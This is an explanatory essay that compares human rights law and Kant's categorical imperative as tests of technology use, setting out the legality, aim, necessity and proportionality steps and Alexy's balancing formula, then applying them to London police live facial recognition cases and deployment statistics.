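# Human rights conventions and Kant's categorical imperative as tests of acceptable technology use

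## What the two tests are and where they come from

Human rights conventions and Kant's categorical imperative are two standards for judging whether a use of technology is acceptable. The conventions are treaties in which states promise to respect and protect certain freedoms of every person. The best known were concluded in the decades after the Second World War. The categorical imperative is the basic principle of morality according to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). In its best-known form, it forbids acting on any principle that one could not want everybody to adopt. People apply both standards to technologies that neither Kant nor the diplomats who drafted the treaties knew of, including police cameras that recognise faces, genetic tests on embryos, weapons that select their own targets and scanners that see through airline passengers' clothes.

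Calling a use of technology a misuse requires some idea of what is wrong, which the word itself doesn't provide. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as the intentional use of artificial intelligence (AI) to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that what counts as harmful is "value-laden", which makes misuse a contentious and political concept. They therefore focus on cases that large parts of society would call harmful, such as designing new toxins or automating fraudulent emails. That is sensible for a paper about policy tools, but it doesn't help judge a use on which society is split.

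In a position paper, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that governments and companies can censor through alignment, the training and filtering that make an AI model behave as its developers intend. Since all alignment suppresses or alters some output, they need a way to tell legitimate use from misuse, and they give two criteria. A use is misuse, even on the strictest definition, if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as the freedoms of expression and thought in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It is also misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decisions nor contest them. Ball and Hackemann grant that societies differ on where legitimate speech ends and punishable hate speech begins, and that anyone judging such a case, including a scientist, is partly influenced by their own background.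 Their definition is enough to condemn a state that makes chatbots refuse to discuss a massacre, but not to decide how strict a hate-speech filter should be.

### The conventions and whom they bind

Ball and Hackemann cite the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948 as a "common standard of achievement for all peoples and all nations". Its thirty articles include rights to privacy, expression and a share in the benefits of scientific advancement. The Declaration is not a convention. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the UN commission during the drafting, told the Assembly, "It is not a treaty; it is not an international agreement", as quoted by the legal scholar Hannum. Nobody thought it binding at the time, though lawyers have since argued over whether parts of it have become binding as customary law.

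Turning the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into binding law took more than a quarter of a century. Tomuschat, in *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, a historical note for the United Nations, explains why one declaration led to two treaties. Western governments held that economic and social rights were more like goals to work towards, whereas states had to respect civil and political rights strictly and at once. In 1966 the General Assembly therefore adopted both the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* and the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, and both entered into force in 1976. Their wording reflects this difference. A party to the economic and social covenant undertakes to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources", while a party to the civil and political covenant undertakes to respect and ensure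 the rights in it, with no such allowance. Article 7 of the civil and political covenant forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent. Article 15 of the economic and social covenant recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, so a lawyer can cite the conventions in favour of a technology as well as against it.

European states had moved faster. The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), usually called the European Convention on Human Rights, covers fewer countries but has a court. Anyone who claims to be the victim of a violation can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, and the member states have undertaken to obey its judgments. The UN Human Rights Committee, which supervises the civil and political covenant, also considers individual complaints, but Tomuschat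 points out that its views are not legally binding. This is why much of the detailed law on contested technologies is European.

All these treaties bind states, at every level of government. In its *General comment No. 31* (2004), the UN Human Rights Committee states that the acts of any public authority, national, regional or local, can make the state responsible, so a state can be responsible for a town council's cameras as well as a ministry's. The obligations do not have "direct horizontal effect", meaning that one private party cannot invoke the Covenant as such against another. But the state must protect people from harm by private parties, and it may itself violate their rights if it fails to take appropriate measures to prevent or punish that harm. A treaty binds only the states that join it. When Tomuschat wrote in 2008, the United States was not a party to the economic and social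 covenant, and China was not a party to the civil and political one.

### Absolute and qualified rights

The rights in these treaties differ in strength. A state may never limit an absolute right. *Limitations permitted by human rights law* (2018), a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, gives the prohibitions on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal laws as examples, and explains that nobody may balance them against a legitimate aim. Most rights are not absolute. A state may limit a qualified right, such as privacy or freedom of expression, under stated conditions. The Council of Europe's *Substantive rights and freedoms*, a factsheet on the European Convention, also describes rights that fall between these two kinds. For example, a state may not weigh the right to liberty against the general public interest, but the right has specific exceptions such as lawful arrest.

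An interrogator who tortures a prisoner with an electric device violates Article 3 of the European Convention, however many lives the answers might save. A police force that systematically records passers-by interferes with their right to private life under Article 8, but an interference is any act that limits the enjoyment of a right, justified or not. The force can try to show that its interference is lawful, has a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. These requirements are the core of the human-rights test. The London policy institute Chatham House therefore objects to the common claim that human rights law simply prohibits facial recognition. It reads the law as ruling out the technology as commonly configured, with mass capture and retention of data, but permitting a properly constrained version where there are good reasons of safety or security.

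A right that a state may not suspend in an emergency is not necessarily absolute, though readers of the treaties sometimes confuse the two. Article 4 of the civil and political covenant lets a state suspend some obligations when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation, but lists articles it may never suspend. One of these is Article 18, which protects freedom of religion. Yet Article 18 allows limits at any time on how people manifest their religion, for reasons that include public safety and health.

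There is also disagreement about whether any of these rights is absolute. Greer, in *Is the Prohibition against Torture, Cruel, Inhuman and Degrading Treatment Really 'Absolute'*, contends that the treaty provisions do not expressly say so and that interpreters have read this into them. The objection looks weak for torture, since the separate UN convention against torture excludes every "exceptional circumstance" as a justification. It is stronger for degrading treatment, where much depends on what counts as degrading.

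### Kant's maxims and formulas

The other test comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which distinguishes two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative tells people what to do if they want something else. A categorical imperative presents an act as necessary in itself, without reference to any further end. Kant remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are of equal worth as instructions, since each achieves its purpose perfectly. Technical know-how in general likewise shows how to reach an end, not whether the end is good. A hypothetical imperative also stops applying to anyone who gives up the aim. "Do not make lying promises, or you will lose your credit" is advice for people who care about their credit. If lying promises are wrong in themselves, the prohibition holds even for someone who will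 never be found out.

Kant's test applies to a maxim, the principle on which a person acts. It helps to write the maxim in the form "I will do this act, in these circumstances, for this purpose". Lumen Learning's *Respect for Persons*, a teaching text, shows why the purpose belongs in it. A father showers to look presentable and his son showers to stop his mother nagging him, so the same act rests on two maxims. Likewise, one clinic may read an embryo's genes to spare a child a fatal disease, and another may do the same laboratory work to sell parents a taller child. Kant holds that the goodness of an act lies in the disposition behind it, whatever the result, so the two clinics must be judged separately.

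Kant states the categorical imperative in several formulas, two of which serve as tests:

- The universal-law test: act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will everyone to act on.
- The humanity test: never treat people, yourself included, merely as means, but always at the same time as ends.

The word "merely" matters because a patient can use a surgeon as a means without doing wrong. On the reading in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics*, the humanity formula requires at least that everyone an action affects could rationally consent to it.

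### Dignity, rights and duties

The two traditions share the word "dignity". Article 1 of the Universal Declaration declares all human beings "free and equal in dignity and rights", and the preambles of both Covenants state that the rights in them "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person". For Kant, dignity is a worth above all price, so a person, unlike a thing with a price, cannot be exchanged for something equivalent. A Kantian and a human rights lawyer will therefore both condemn torture, and in similar words.

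The link is looser than the shared vocabulary suggests. Neither the Declaration nor the Covenants define dignity or mention Kant. The UN texts ascribe dignity to "all members of the human family", whereas Kant ties it to the capacity for reason and morality. Kantians therefore face a hard question about whether infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities have dignity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* discusses in part of a section.

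The two tests also differ in who owes what to whom. Suppose a man uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a colleague without her consent. Under the civil and political covenant, she has a right to legal protection from the state against attacks on her privacy and honour. If the law offers her none, her claim under the treaty is against her government. For a Kantian, the duty is the man's, whether or not his country has ratified any treaty and whether or not she ever sees the picture. But Kant's principle gives her no court to go to. Some Kantian duties do not correspond to another person's right, since Kant thought people also have duties to themselves.

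### Why people choose one or the other

The case for judging technology by human rights is mostly practical. Chatham House, which makes this case for AI, finds that many published sets of AI principles do not mention human rights and that only about 15 per cent of those that do use them as a framework. Governments on every continent know the core treaties, and every state is party to at least some of them. Human rights law has a settled method for weighing competing interests, and in many countries a person can take the government to court over a breach. "Ethics", by contrast, exists in many competing versions, and a company can adopt the one that suits it. Chatham House quotes the human rights lawyer Philip Alston: "as long as you are focused on ethics, it's mine against yours". Even so, the institute calls human rights necessary but not sufficient, a baseline to which others may add, partly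 because case law develops more slowly than technology.

Some of this is too generous to the law. Chatham House calls the meaning of human rights obligations reasonably well understood, but concedes that the limits of freedom of thought, an absolute right, remain unclear because hardly anyone challenged that right before an industry grew up around influencing people. It is also unclear how far states' signatures express real moral agreement. The complaint about ethics doesn't apply to Kant in the same way as to a corporate code, since no company can rewrite the *Groundwork*.

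Kant's test is attractive because it is general. Kant sought grounds "valid for every rational being as such", so the test applies to a private citizen, a company, or the government of a country that has signed no human rights convention. People can use it before any court has ruled, and they can also use it to judge the law itself. Quoting a treaty can't settle whether the treaty permits the right things, but a principle that does not depend on the treaty might. The drawback is that no institution has authority to decide what Kant's principle requires in a given case, so careful Kantians who disagree can resolve the matter only by argument.

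### Judging the use and judging the decision

Both tests are mainly substantive, meaning they assess the use itself by its content or effects. A procedural test assesses whether the decision about the use was made fairly. With airport body scanners, someone applying a substantive test asks whether finding weapons justifies producing an image of each passenger's body. Someone applying a procedural test asks who made the decision, whether passengers had a say, whether the authority published its reasons and whether anyone can get the decision reviewed.

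The separation is not complete. The civil and political covenant contains procedural guarantees, such as a fair hearing and the right to take part in public affairs. Ball and Hackemann's second kind of misuse is also partly procedural, since it depends on whether users can see and contest what a developer has decided for them. Chatham House separates the standards that AI should meet from the processes for ensuring that it does, but those processes presuppose agreement on the standards. A procedural test is harder to carry out without that agreement.

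The hard cases involve reasonable disagreement, meaning moral disagreement that persists among informed people who argue in good faith. Hate speech is arguably one such case. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects expression but allows restrictions necessary to respect the rights of others, while Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. Two governments can accept both articles, know the same facts and argue honestly, and still want an AI company to block different jokes.

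## Testing a use against human-rights conventions, step by step

Two governments that would block different jokes can still test their rules by asking the same questions in the same order. The four parts of the human-rights test (a legal basis, a legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality) give a useful answer only after the person applying them has specified what is being tested, identified the right affected and checked that this right is not absolute.

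The treaties word the conditions differently. Article 17 of the civil and political covenant forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy and lists no aims that could justify interference. Article 19(3) of the same covenant allows only restrictions on expression that "are provided by law and are necessary" for listed purposes. Article 8(2) of the European Convention allows an interference with private life that is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society", again for listed purposes. None of these provisions mentions proportionality.

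Much of the detail comes from two interpretive texts, neither of which binds states as the covenant does. According to the introduction to the AAICJ's *Siracusa Principles*, the American Association for the International Commission of Jurists convened 31 experts at Siracusa, Italy, in spring 1984 to work out what the covenant's limitation clauses mean. The resulting text, available as the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), requires a "necessary" limitation to rest on a ground that the relevant article recognises, respond to a pressing public or social need, pursue a legitimate aim, and be proportionate to that aim.

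The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) sets out similar conditions for restricting expression. It does not cover privacy, but *United Nation Cybercrime Treaty Negotiations*, a paper on those talks, notes that the Committee has applied the same requirements to other rights, however the article is worded. A lawyer can therefore read the four parts into the word "arbitrary" in Article 17.

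To illustrate most of the steps, suppose a government orders phone networks to block a messaging app nationwide during school exams because pupils have used it to share stolen exam papers.

### Fixing what is under test

Whether app-blocking is compatible with human rights depends on what is being tested. It could be the technology (software that filters traffic), a policy (a standing rule that the ministry may block apps in exam season), one deployment (this June's block) or one incident (a doctor who could not reach a patient's family on the second morning). Each needs different evidence. The evidence for a policy is mainly the text of the rule and the safeguards around it, while for a deployment it is the order itself, including its area, duration and stated reasons.

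A policy and a particular deployment under it can also get different answers. The Human Rights Committee requires proportionality both in the law that frames a restriction and in how officials and courts apply it, so a sound policy can contain a bad deployment. A single bad incident does not condemn a policy if officials broke the rules and the victim got a remedy. Public arguments often miss this distinction, with defenders describing the technology's best possible use while critics describe its worst incident.

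It helps to write down in one sentence who does what to whom, with which tool, for how long and for what purpose. The purpose matters because, under both *General comment No. 34* and the Siracusa Principles, a state may apply a restriction only for the purpose the law prescribed it for. If a health ministry builds a database of people's contacts during an epidemic and the police later search it for burglars, the search is a new use and needs its own test.

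### Naming the right and the interference

Under the European Convention, the person who complains carries the burden at this step. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* (2024) explains that an applicant must show that the complaint concerns private life, family life, home or correspondence. The Court reads these terms broadly, and considers whether a public authority has interfered only after the applicant has shown this. The relevant evidence is what the tool records, keeps, reveals or blocks, and for whom; its benefits are considered later. In the exam case, the right is freedom of expression, which includes receiving information as well as sending it, and the block interferes with it for every user of the app.

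Users could not send messages, which is an interference even if it had a good purpose and most people didn't mind. Those points may matter later in the test, but the usual mistake is to use them to deny the interference.

Sometimes the complaint is that the state did too little. The European Court found against Sweden because Swedish law did not clearly make it a crime to film a naked child covertly. In such cases the Court looks for a fair balance instead of going through the four parts. It considers how important the victim's interest is and whether the duty the victim wants to place on the state is narrow and precise or broad and indeterminate.

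### Checking for an absolute right

If the right is absolute, a use that infringes it fails the test without further steps. In a comment excerpted in *General Comments and Recommendations*, the Human Rights Committee states that the text of the covenant article against torture and experiments without consent "allows of no limitation". A ministry that tested a brain implant on unwilling prisoners therefore could not defend the experiment by citing the implant's potential medical benefits.

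Freedom of opinion is also absolute, unlike freedom of expression. In *General comment No. 34* the Committee allows no exception to the right to hold opinions and forbids penalising anyone for their "actual, perceived or supposed opinions". If police detain people because software has inferred from their reading habits that they support a banned party, the detention violates this right even if the inference is wrong. The covenant's list of rights that a state may never suspend in an emergency omits freedom of opinion, but the Committee holds that suspending it can never be necessary, so checking a use against that list alone would miss this right.

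With an absolute right, the only question is whether the act falls within the right, and the person invoking it has to show that it does. It is a mistake to stretch an absolute right to cover anything unpleasant in order to avoid weighing competing interests. An intrusive camera is not necessarily "degrading treatment", and claiming that it is may distract from a strong complaint about privacy.

### Legality

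The burden then lies with the state, which must first produce the law that authorised the interference, since a practice alone is not enough. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, a case about the secret interception of communications, the European Court of Human Rights required the measure to have some basis in domestic law and to be compatible with the rule of law.

*General comment No. 34* also requires that the public can read the law, that it is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and that it does not give officials "unfettered discretion". Traditional, religious or customary law does not qualify as a basis for restricting expression. The Siracusa Principles add that the law must already be in force when the state applies the limitation, and must provide safeguards and remedies against abuse. For secret surveillance, the law need not let suspects foresee a wiretap,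 since they would then avoid using the phone. But people must be able to learn from the law the kind of circumstances in which the authorities may use such powers.

Useful evidence includes statutes, published codes, the wording of authorisations, records of independent review, and judgments showing how courts have read the rules. The common mistake is to stop after finding a statute. In a Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the provisions under which an insurer had watched a woman after an accident were not clear and precise.

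A Maltese case concerned access to IVF. The law described it as "desirable" that the woman be between 25 and 42. The Maltese courts seemed to accept that this left some flexibility, but the authority treated 42 as a fixed limit and refused a couple treatment. The European Court called the authorities' interpretation "incoherent" and held that the refusal was not in accordance with the law, so it did not have to decide whether 42 was a fair limit.

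Failing this step is enough for a violation, so the European Court need not consider the aim or necessity. In some cases, though, it has found the quality of the law so closely related to necessity that it discussed the two together.

The exam block probably fails here if its only basis is a telecommunications act that lets the minister restrict services "in the public interest". Nobody could tell from those words when a block was coming or what would make one unlawful.

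### Legitimate aim

The state must then name an aim that the treaty recognises, and these aims vary by treaty and by right. Under the European Convention, a government may defend an interference with privacy by citing the country's economic well-being. Article 19(3) of the covenant does not include that ground, and the Human Rights Committee will not accept a ground missing from that paragraph, even one that would justify limits on another right.

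The government also has to show that the authorities had this aim in mind when they acted, so minutes, ministerial statements and the original order are better evidence than a purpose that lawyers supply afterwards. Few cases fail at this step. The European Court admits that its review of the aim is usually "quite succinct", and it accepted that France could ban full-face veils in public to protect other people's right to live in a space that makes "living together" easier. But it sometimes finds no legitimate aim, as when Romania could offer no legitimate justification for letting journalists publish pictures of a man held before trial.

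The usual mistake is to state the aim too broadly, as with "living together". Almost any measure serves "security" or "public order" to some extent, and aims this broad make the next two steps useless, because nobody can say whether a milder measure would have achieved them. The Siracusa Principles define such aims narrowly to prevent this. A state may invoke national security only to protect the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force, and not against "merely local or relatively isolated threats to law and order". A state that invokes public morals must show that the limitation is essential to respect for the community's fundamental values. *General comment No. 34* adds that limits based on public morals may not rest on principles drawn exclusively from a single tradition.

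A good check is whether the aim is specific enough that one could find out if the measure had failed. "Stopping the circulation of stolen papers between seven and ten on exam mornings" passes, while "protecting the integrity of education" is too vague.

### Necessity

A measure is necessary only if it contributes to its aim and no milder measure is available that would achieve that aim. The state has to show both. *General comment No. 34* requires the state to demonstrate "in specific and individualized fashion the precise nature of the threat", and a direct and immediate connection between that threat and the expression it restricts. General statements that crime is rising or that technology helps criminals don't meet this standard. Trial results, before-and-after figures, and a record of which alternatives officials considered and why they rejected them come much closer.

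The Committee has held that a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect another community's language, fails if the state could protect that language without restricting expression. But it accepted that a restriction was necessary when Canada moved a teacher who had published material hostile to a religious community to a post outside the classroom, to protect pupils of that faith. The teacher kept a job and could go on publishing, so this was far from the harshest measure available.

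People skip this step more than any other, going straight from "the aim is serious" to "the intrusion is worth it". A subtler mistake is to compare the measure with doing nothing rather than with a less intrusive alternative. If cameras cut thefts at a station by a fifth and better lighting would have cut them by almost as much, the cameras contribute only the small difference. In the exam case, invigilators could collect phones at the door, and the ministry could print the papers later or prosecute the people who sell them. The Committee also holds that restrictions on websites and similar systems should generally target specific content, and that generic bans are incompatible with the covenant. The block therefore fails the necessity test even if the law behind it is perfectly drafted.

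The step is less decisive when the milder measure is also somewhat less effective. *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity* (Ríos Carrillo, 2024) restates the requirement as being that less burdensome means could not achieve the end equally well. On that reading, a state passes this step if it shows that its intrusive measure works slightly better, and whether the small gain is worth the large intrusion is left to the last step. The Siracusa Principles allow "no more restrictive means than are required" for the purpose, which has the same result once a state defines its purpose as the greatest possible reduction in crime.

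The European Court allows states some latitude in these judgments, called the margin of appreciation. The Committee explicitly refuses to apply this margin to freedom of expression, so a state can win before one body and lose before the other on the same facts.

### Proportionality and Alexy's formula

The last step, proportionality in the narrow sense, is to decide whether the measure does more harm than good. The state still has to justify the measure, but the evidence is now of two kinds. One kind shows how many people the measure affects, how deeply and for how long. The other shows how much harm would follow without the measure, and how certain that estimate is.

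The German legal theorist Robert Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, gave this step its best-known formal statement. His Law of Balancing holds that the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He breaks this down into separate judgments and combines them in a formula:

W = (I1 · W1 · R1) / (I2 · W2 · R2)

The number 1 marks the right that the state interferes with, and 2 marks the competing right or public good. I1 is the seriousness of the interference, and I2 is the seriousness of the damage to the competing right or good if the state did not interfere. W1 and W2 are the weights of the two principles apart from any case, and they cancel out when equal. Life, for example, weighs more than general freedom of action. R1 and R2 are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. Alexy scores a light interference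 as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. He scores reliable assumptions as 1, plausible ones as 1/2, and those that are merely not evidently false as 1/4. If W, the concrete weight of the right, is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If W is below 1, the measure passes.

Alexy applies the scale to German constitutional cases, though the judges used no numbers. The court considered compulsory health warnings on tobacco a minor interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their trade, and the health reasons weighty, which gives 1/4. In another case, a lower court ordered a satirical magazine to pay a paraplegic reserve officer 12,000 marks for calling him a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". The constitutional court treated the award as a serious interference with free expression. It found that "born Murderer", one of a series of plays on people's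 birth names, injured the officer moderately at most. That gives 4/2 = 2, so the award for that phrase could not stand. It found that "cripple" was a serious attack on his dignity, which gives 4/4 = 1, and saw no flaw in the award for it.

Now take a health ministry that records which phones come near each other during an epidemic. Everyone agrees that the interference with privacy is certain and, let us say, moderate. The benefit would be serious, since it means fewer deaths, but the evidence that the system finds infections in time is only plausible. With equal abstract weights:

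W = (2 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 1 × 1/2) = 2/2 = 1

The formula cannot break this tie. Alexy calls such cases stalemates and holds that they leave discretion, which matters for dividing decisions between the legislature and the courts. He uses the same figures to explain a German judgment that upheld the criminal ban on cannabis. The court had accepted the legislature's assumptions about the drug's dangers as merely "maintainable", so Alexy infers that the court cannot have regarded the loss of liberty as more than moderate.

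Varying the inputs shows how much W depends on each. The values below assume that the interference is certain, the benefit is serious and the abstract weights are equal.

| Interference | Benefit reliable | Benefit plausible | Benefit not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Stronger evidence would decide the epidemic case in the ministry's favour, and weaker evidence against it, even if nobody's values changed. The most common mistake at this step is to score a hoped-for benefit as certain. A serious, certain interference never scores below 1 on this scale, however good the evidence for the benefit.

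Alexy lets a measure stand when the two sides tie, but the formula alone does not adequately justify this. His rule suits a court reviewing an elected legislature. The Siracusa Principles, however, place the burden of justification on the state and require limitation clauses to be read in favour of the right. A state that can show only a tie has arguably not met that burden. *Una vez más*, a paper in Spanish on a rival version of the formula, argues that the laws of balancing merely limit discretion and do not rank one principle above another, and that Alexy's mathematics misstates this. If that is right, W = 1 means only that the decision has broken neither law, not that the two sides weigh exactly the same.

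The numbers chosen for seriousness are a further assumption. If the scale ran 1, 2, 3, the epidemic case would come out at 2/(3 × 1/2), or about 1.33, and the ministry would lose. Any rising scale gives the same verdict when both sides' evidence and abstract weights are equal, but when one side is discounted for doubtful evidence, the spacing of the scale can decide the case.

Alexy defends steep steps with the example of life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street. On a finer scale of nine grades that doubles at each grade, the prisoner's freedom outweighs the reason for jailing him by 256 to 1, whereas subtracting grades on an evenly spaced scale gives a difference of only 8. This fits his view that rights gain force disproportionately as interferences become graver. The example supports a scale that steepens, but not one that exactly doubles. Alexy says that the numbers only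 illustrate the structure, and that nobody can measure interferences on a continuous scale.

### The objection that rights and benefits share no scale

Some critics reject the weighing altogether. They argue that privacy and public health are different kinds of value, with no common unit of measurement. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Alexy quotes, held that without rational standards, weighing happens "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?*, the legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis criticises the European Court's balancing as "a misguided quest for precision and objectivity". In *Proportionality, Balancing, and the Cult of Constitutional Rights Scholarship* (online 2015), Grégoire Webber argues that the principle "conceals more than it reveals" in reasoning about rights. On this view, a judge who writes "2 against 4" has already made a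 moral judgment that nobody can examine.

Alexy replies that judges compare how important privacy and health each are for the constitution, so nobody needs to compare the two directly. This gives judges a common point of view, and a rough scale such as light, moderate and serious is enough for the comparison. People can dispute whether an interference is serious, but they give reasons that others can answer. He claims only that the formula shows which judgments a decision depends on, not that it supplies them.

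This works better for one country's constitution than for a treaty among many countries. Judges on Germany's constitutional court share a text, a line of precedent and a legal culture. States that have ratified the covenant share the text, but it is much less clear that they agree on, for instance, how grave an insult to religion is.

Ríos Carrillo agrees with the critics that balancing cannot be a trade between amounts, but thinks some sceptics give up too soon when they conclude that courts should put up with proportionality's defects for lack of anything better, or that judges should leave hard cases to the legislature. Ríos Carrillo draws instead on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such things "on a par". If the epidemic system and the loss of privacy it causes were exactly equal in value,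 a slight improvement, such as deleting the data a day sooner, should settle the matter. But most people who found the choice hard before would still find it hard, which suggests that the two were never equal. If so, the 1 in the worked example is misleading, because it looks like a tie that any small change would break.

The objection seems strongest in the middle of the scale. Hardly anyone denies that a printed warning on a cigarette packet is a smaller matter than the illness it may prevent, so the values can't be wholly incomparable. In close cases, however, the formula mostly records a judgment someone has made on other grounds. It is still helpful, because an opponent can see whether the disagreement is about I1 or R2.

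### Where the test gives firm answers

Many cases are decided before the balancing stage. The test is firmest where a use falls within an absolute right, where no adequate law authorises it, or where a milder measure would plainly work as well. These questions are mostly about facts and legal texts, so people with quite different views of privacy or security can agree on the answers. The test also gives clear results at the extremes of proportionality, as with the cigar stub. Because the state must prove its case, a lack of time to collect evidence counts against the measure.

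A finding that a use breaches an absolute right is final for that use, but if the Court finds only that the law was too vague, the state can write a clearer one. After the IVF judgment, Malta could enact a firm upper age limit of 42. A couple who challenged it would need to argue that the limit itself was unjustified, and the Court allows states more room on sensitive moral questions where European countries disagree.

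## A worked example: police facial recognition in London

British police have already replaced vague rules on live facial recognition with clearer ones, as Malta could after the IVF judgment. The cameras scan the faces of passers-by and immediately compare them with a police list of wanted people. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the rules of South Wales Police too loose. In April 2026 the High Court upheld the more detailed rules of London's Metropolitan Police (the Met). London is a good example for the four-part test because the Met publishes figures for every deployment and the High Court ruled on only one of the four parts.

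The software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores how closely it resembles each face on the list, which police call a watchlist. If a score passes a threshold, officers get an alert, compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. If no score passes the threshold, the system deletes the data immediately. London's watchlists in 2026 have held about 15,000 to 19,000 people.

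### What the courts decided

Edward Bridges brought the first case after South Wales Police scanned him in Cardiff. The judgment by Holgate and Farbey (2026) in the later London case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describes what happened to his claim. The High Court held in 2019 that the cameras interfere with private life under Article 8 of the European Convention. An ordinary police photograph taken in the street does not, but facial recognition extracts data unique to the person, which is an interference even if the system discards the data almost at once.

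The Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court that the interference with Bridges's privacy was proportionate. But it held that the interference failed the test of legality, because the rules left officers too free to choose who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went.

The London case began on 23 February 2024, when cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people, to his brother. The brother was on bail, suspected of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson himself. Officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued. While the claim was pending, the Met rewrote its policy and agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. The judges therefore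 ruled on the new policy of September 2024, not on how the police had treated him.

According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the new policy allows deployments in three use cases only:

- at crime hotspots or missing-person hotspots;
- in protective security operations, for major events or critical national infrastructure;
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place.

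Most of the argument was about crime hotspots. According to the legal blog Inforrm, Met analysts lay a grid of hexagons over London and score each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top 25 per cent for its command unit, the division of the force that polices that part of the city. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) quotes the policy, which describes a hotspot as about 300 to 500 metres across and also includes areas where crime is rising unusually fast. Officers may rely on crime data, intelligence or "operational experience". An officer of at least superintendent rank must normally authorise the deployment, after assessing whether it is proportionate.

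The claimants argued that "operational experience" let officers use the cameras wherever they liked. Holgate and Farbey read the phrase as the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge. They contrasted it with a counter-terrorism power, condemned by the European Court of Human Rights, that let an officer stop and search people on a hunch. That seems a fair reading of the policy. But the 25 per cent rule ranks places and sets no minimum amount of crime, so a quarter of the hexagons qualify even in the safest command unit. This is acceptable for legality, but it doesn't show that any of those places needs cameras. The claimants offered an expert's analysis of how much of London the policy covers, but the court refused to admit it because coverage did not bear on the legal issue.

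### What the 2026 court was not asked

The claimants did not challenge proportionality, and Holgate and Farbey note that they raised no issue about justification. They also did not argue that the Met had breached its statutory duty to consider equality. The judges declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, south London, because doing so "would involve speculation".

In a Metropolitan Police statement, Commissioner Mark Rowley welcomed the judgment as confirmation that the Met was right to use the technology and was acting lawfully. The judgment supports the claim of lawfulness, but only on the clarity of the rules. Inforrm reports that Thompson intends to appeal. Even if he wins, the Met could write another policy, and whether its use of the technology is necessary and proportionate would still be undecided.

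### Aim and necessity

Nobody in the London case disputed that the cameras serve a legitimate aim, preventing crime. More narrowly, they are meant to find people on the watchlist as they pass through high-crime streets.

In its annual report on live facial recognition for September 2024 to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police counted 3,147,436 faces, 2,077 alerts, 10 false alerts and 962 arrests. The number of arrests per face has hardly changed since then. The rows of the Met's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log running from 6 January to 16 October, add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces and about 1,500 arrests.

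Results vary considerably by location. Campbell-Lange (2026), in *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of 'facial recognition'*, reports more than a million faces scanned and 147 arrests in Westminster in 2025. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* covers a six-month pilot in Croydon, where the Met fixed cameras to lampposts and buildings. The British Transport Police ran a trial at London stations. In June, Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported that the trial had scanned over 330,000 faces without one correct alert. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that by September it had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, and the cameras had still not led directly to an arrest.

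| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 962 | about 3,270 |
| Met, January to October 2026 | about 4.65 million | about 1,500 | about 3,100 |
| Westminster, 2025 | over 1 million | 147 | over 6,800 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | about 2,720 |
| British Transport Police, to September 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | none made |

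The rows overlap in part, and the same shopper counts twice if she walks past twice.

An arrest count shows that the cameras contribute to the aim, but necessity depends on how many of the 962 arrests the police would have made by less intrusive means. Some cases suggest that the cameras were necessary. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) describes how an alert at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival led officers to a man the courts had wanted since 2015 for harassing a woman. Ordinary methods had evidently not found him, though the release does not mention how hard anyone had looked.

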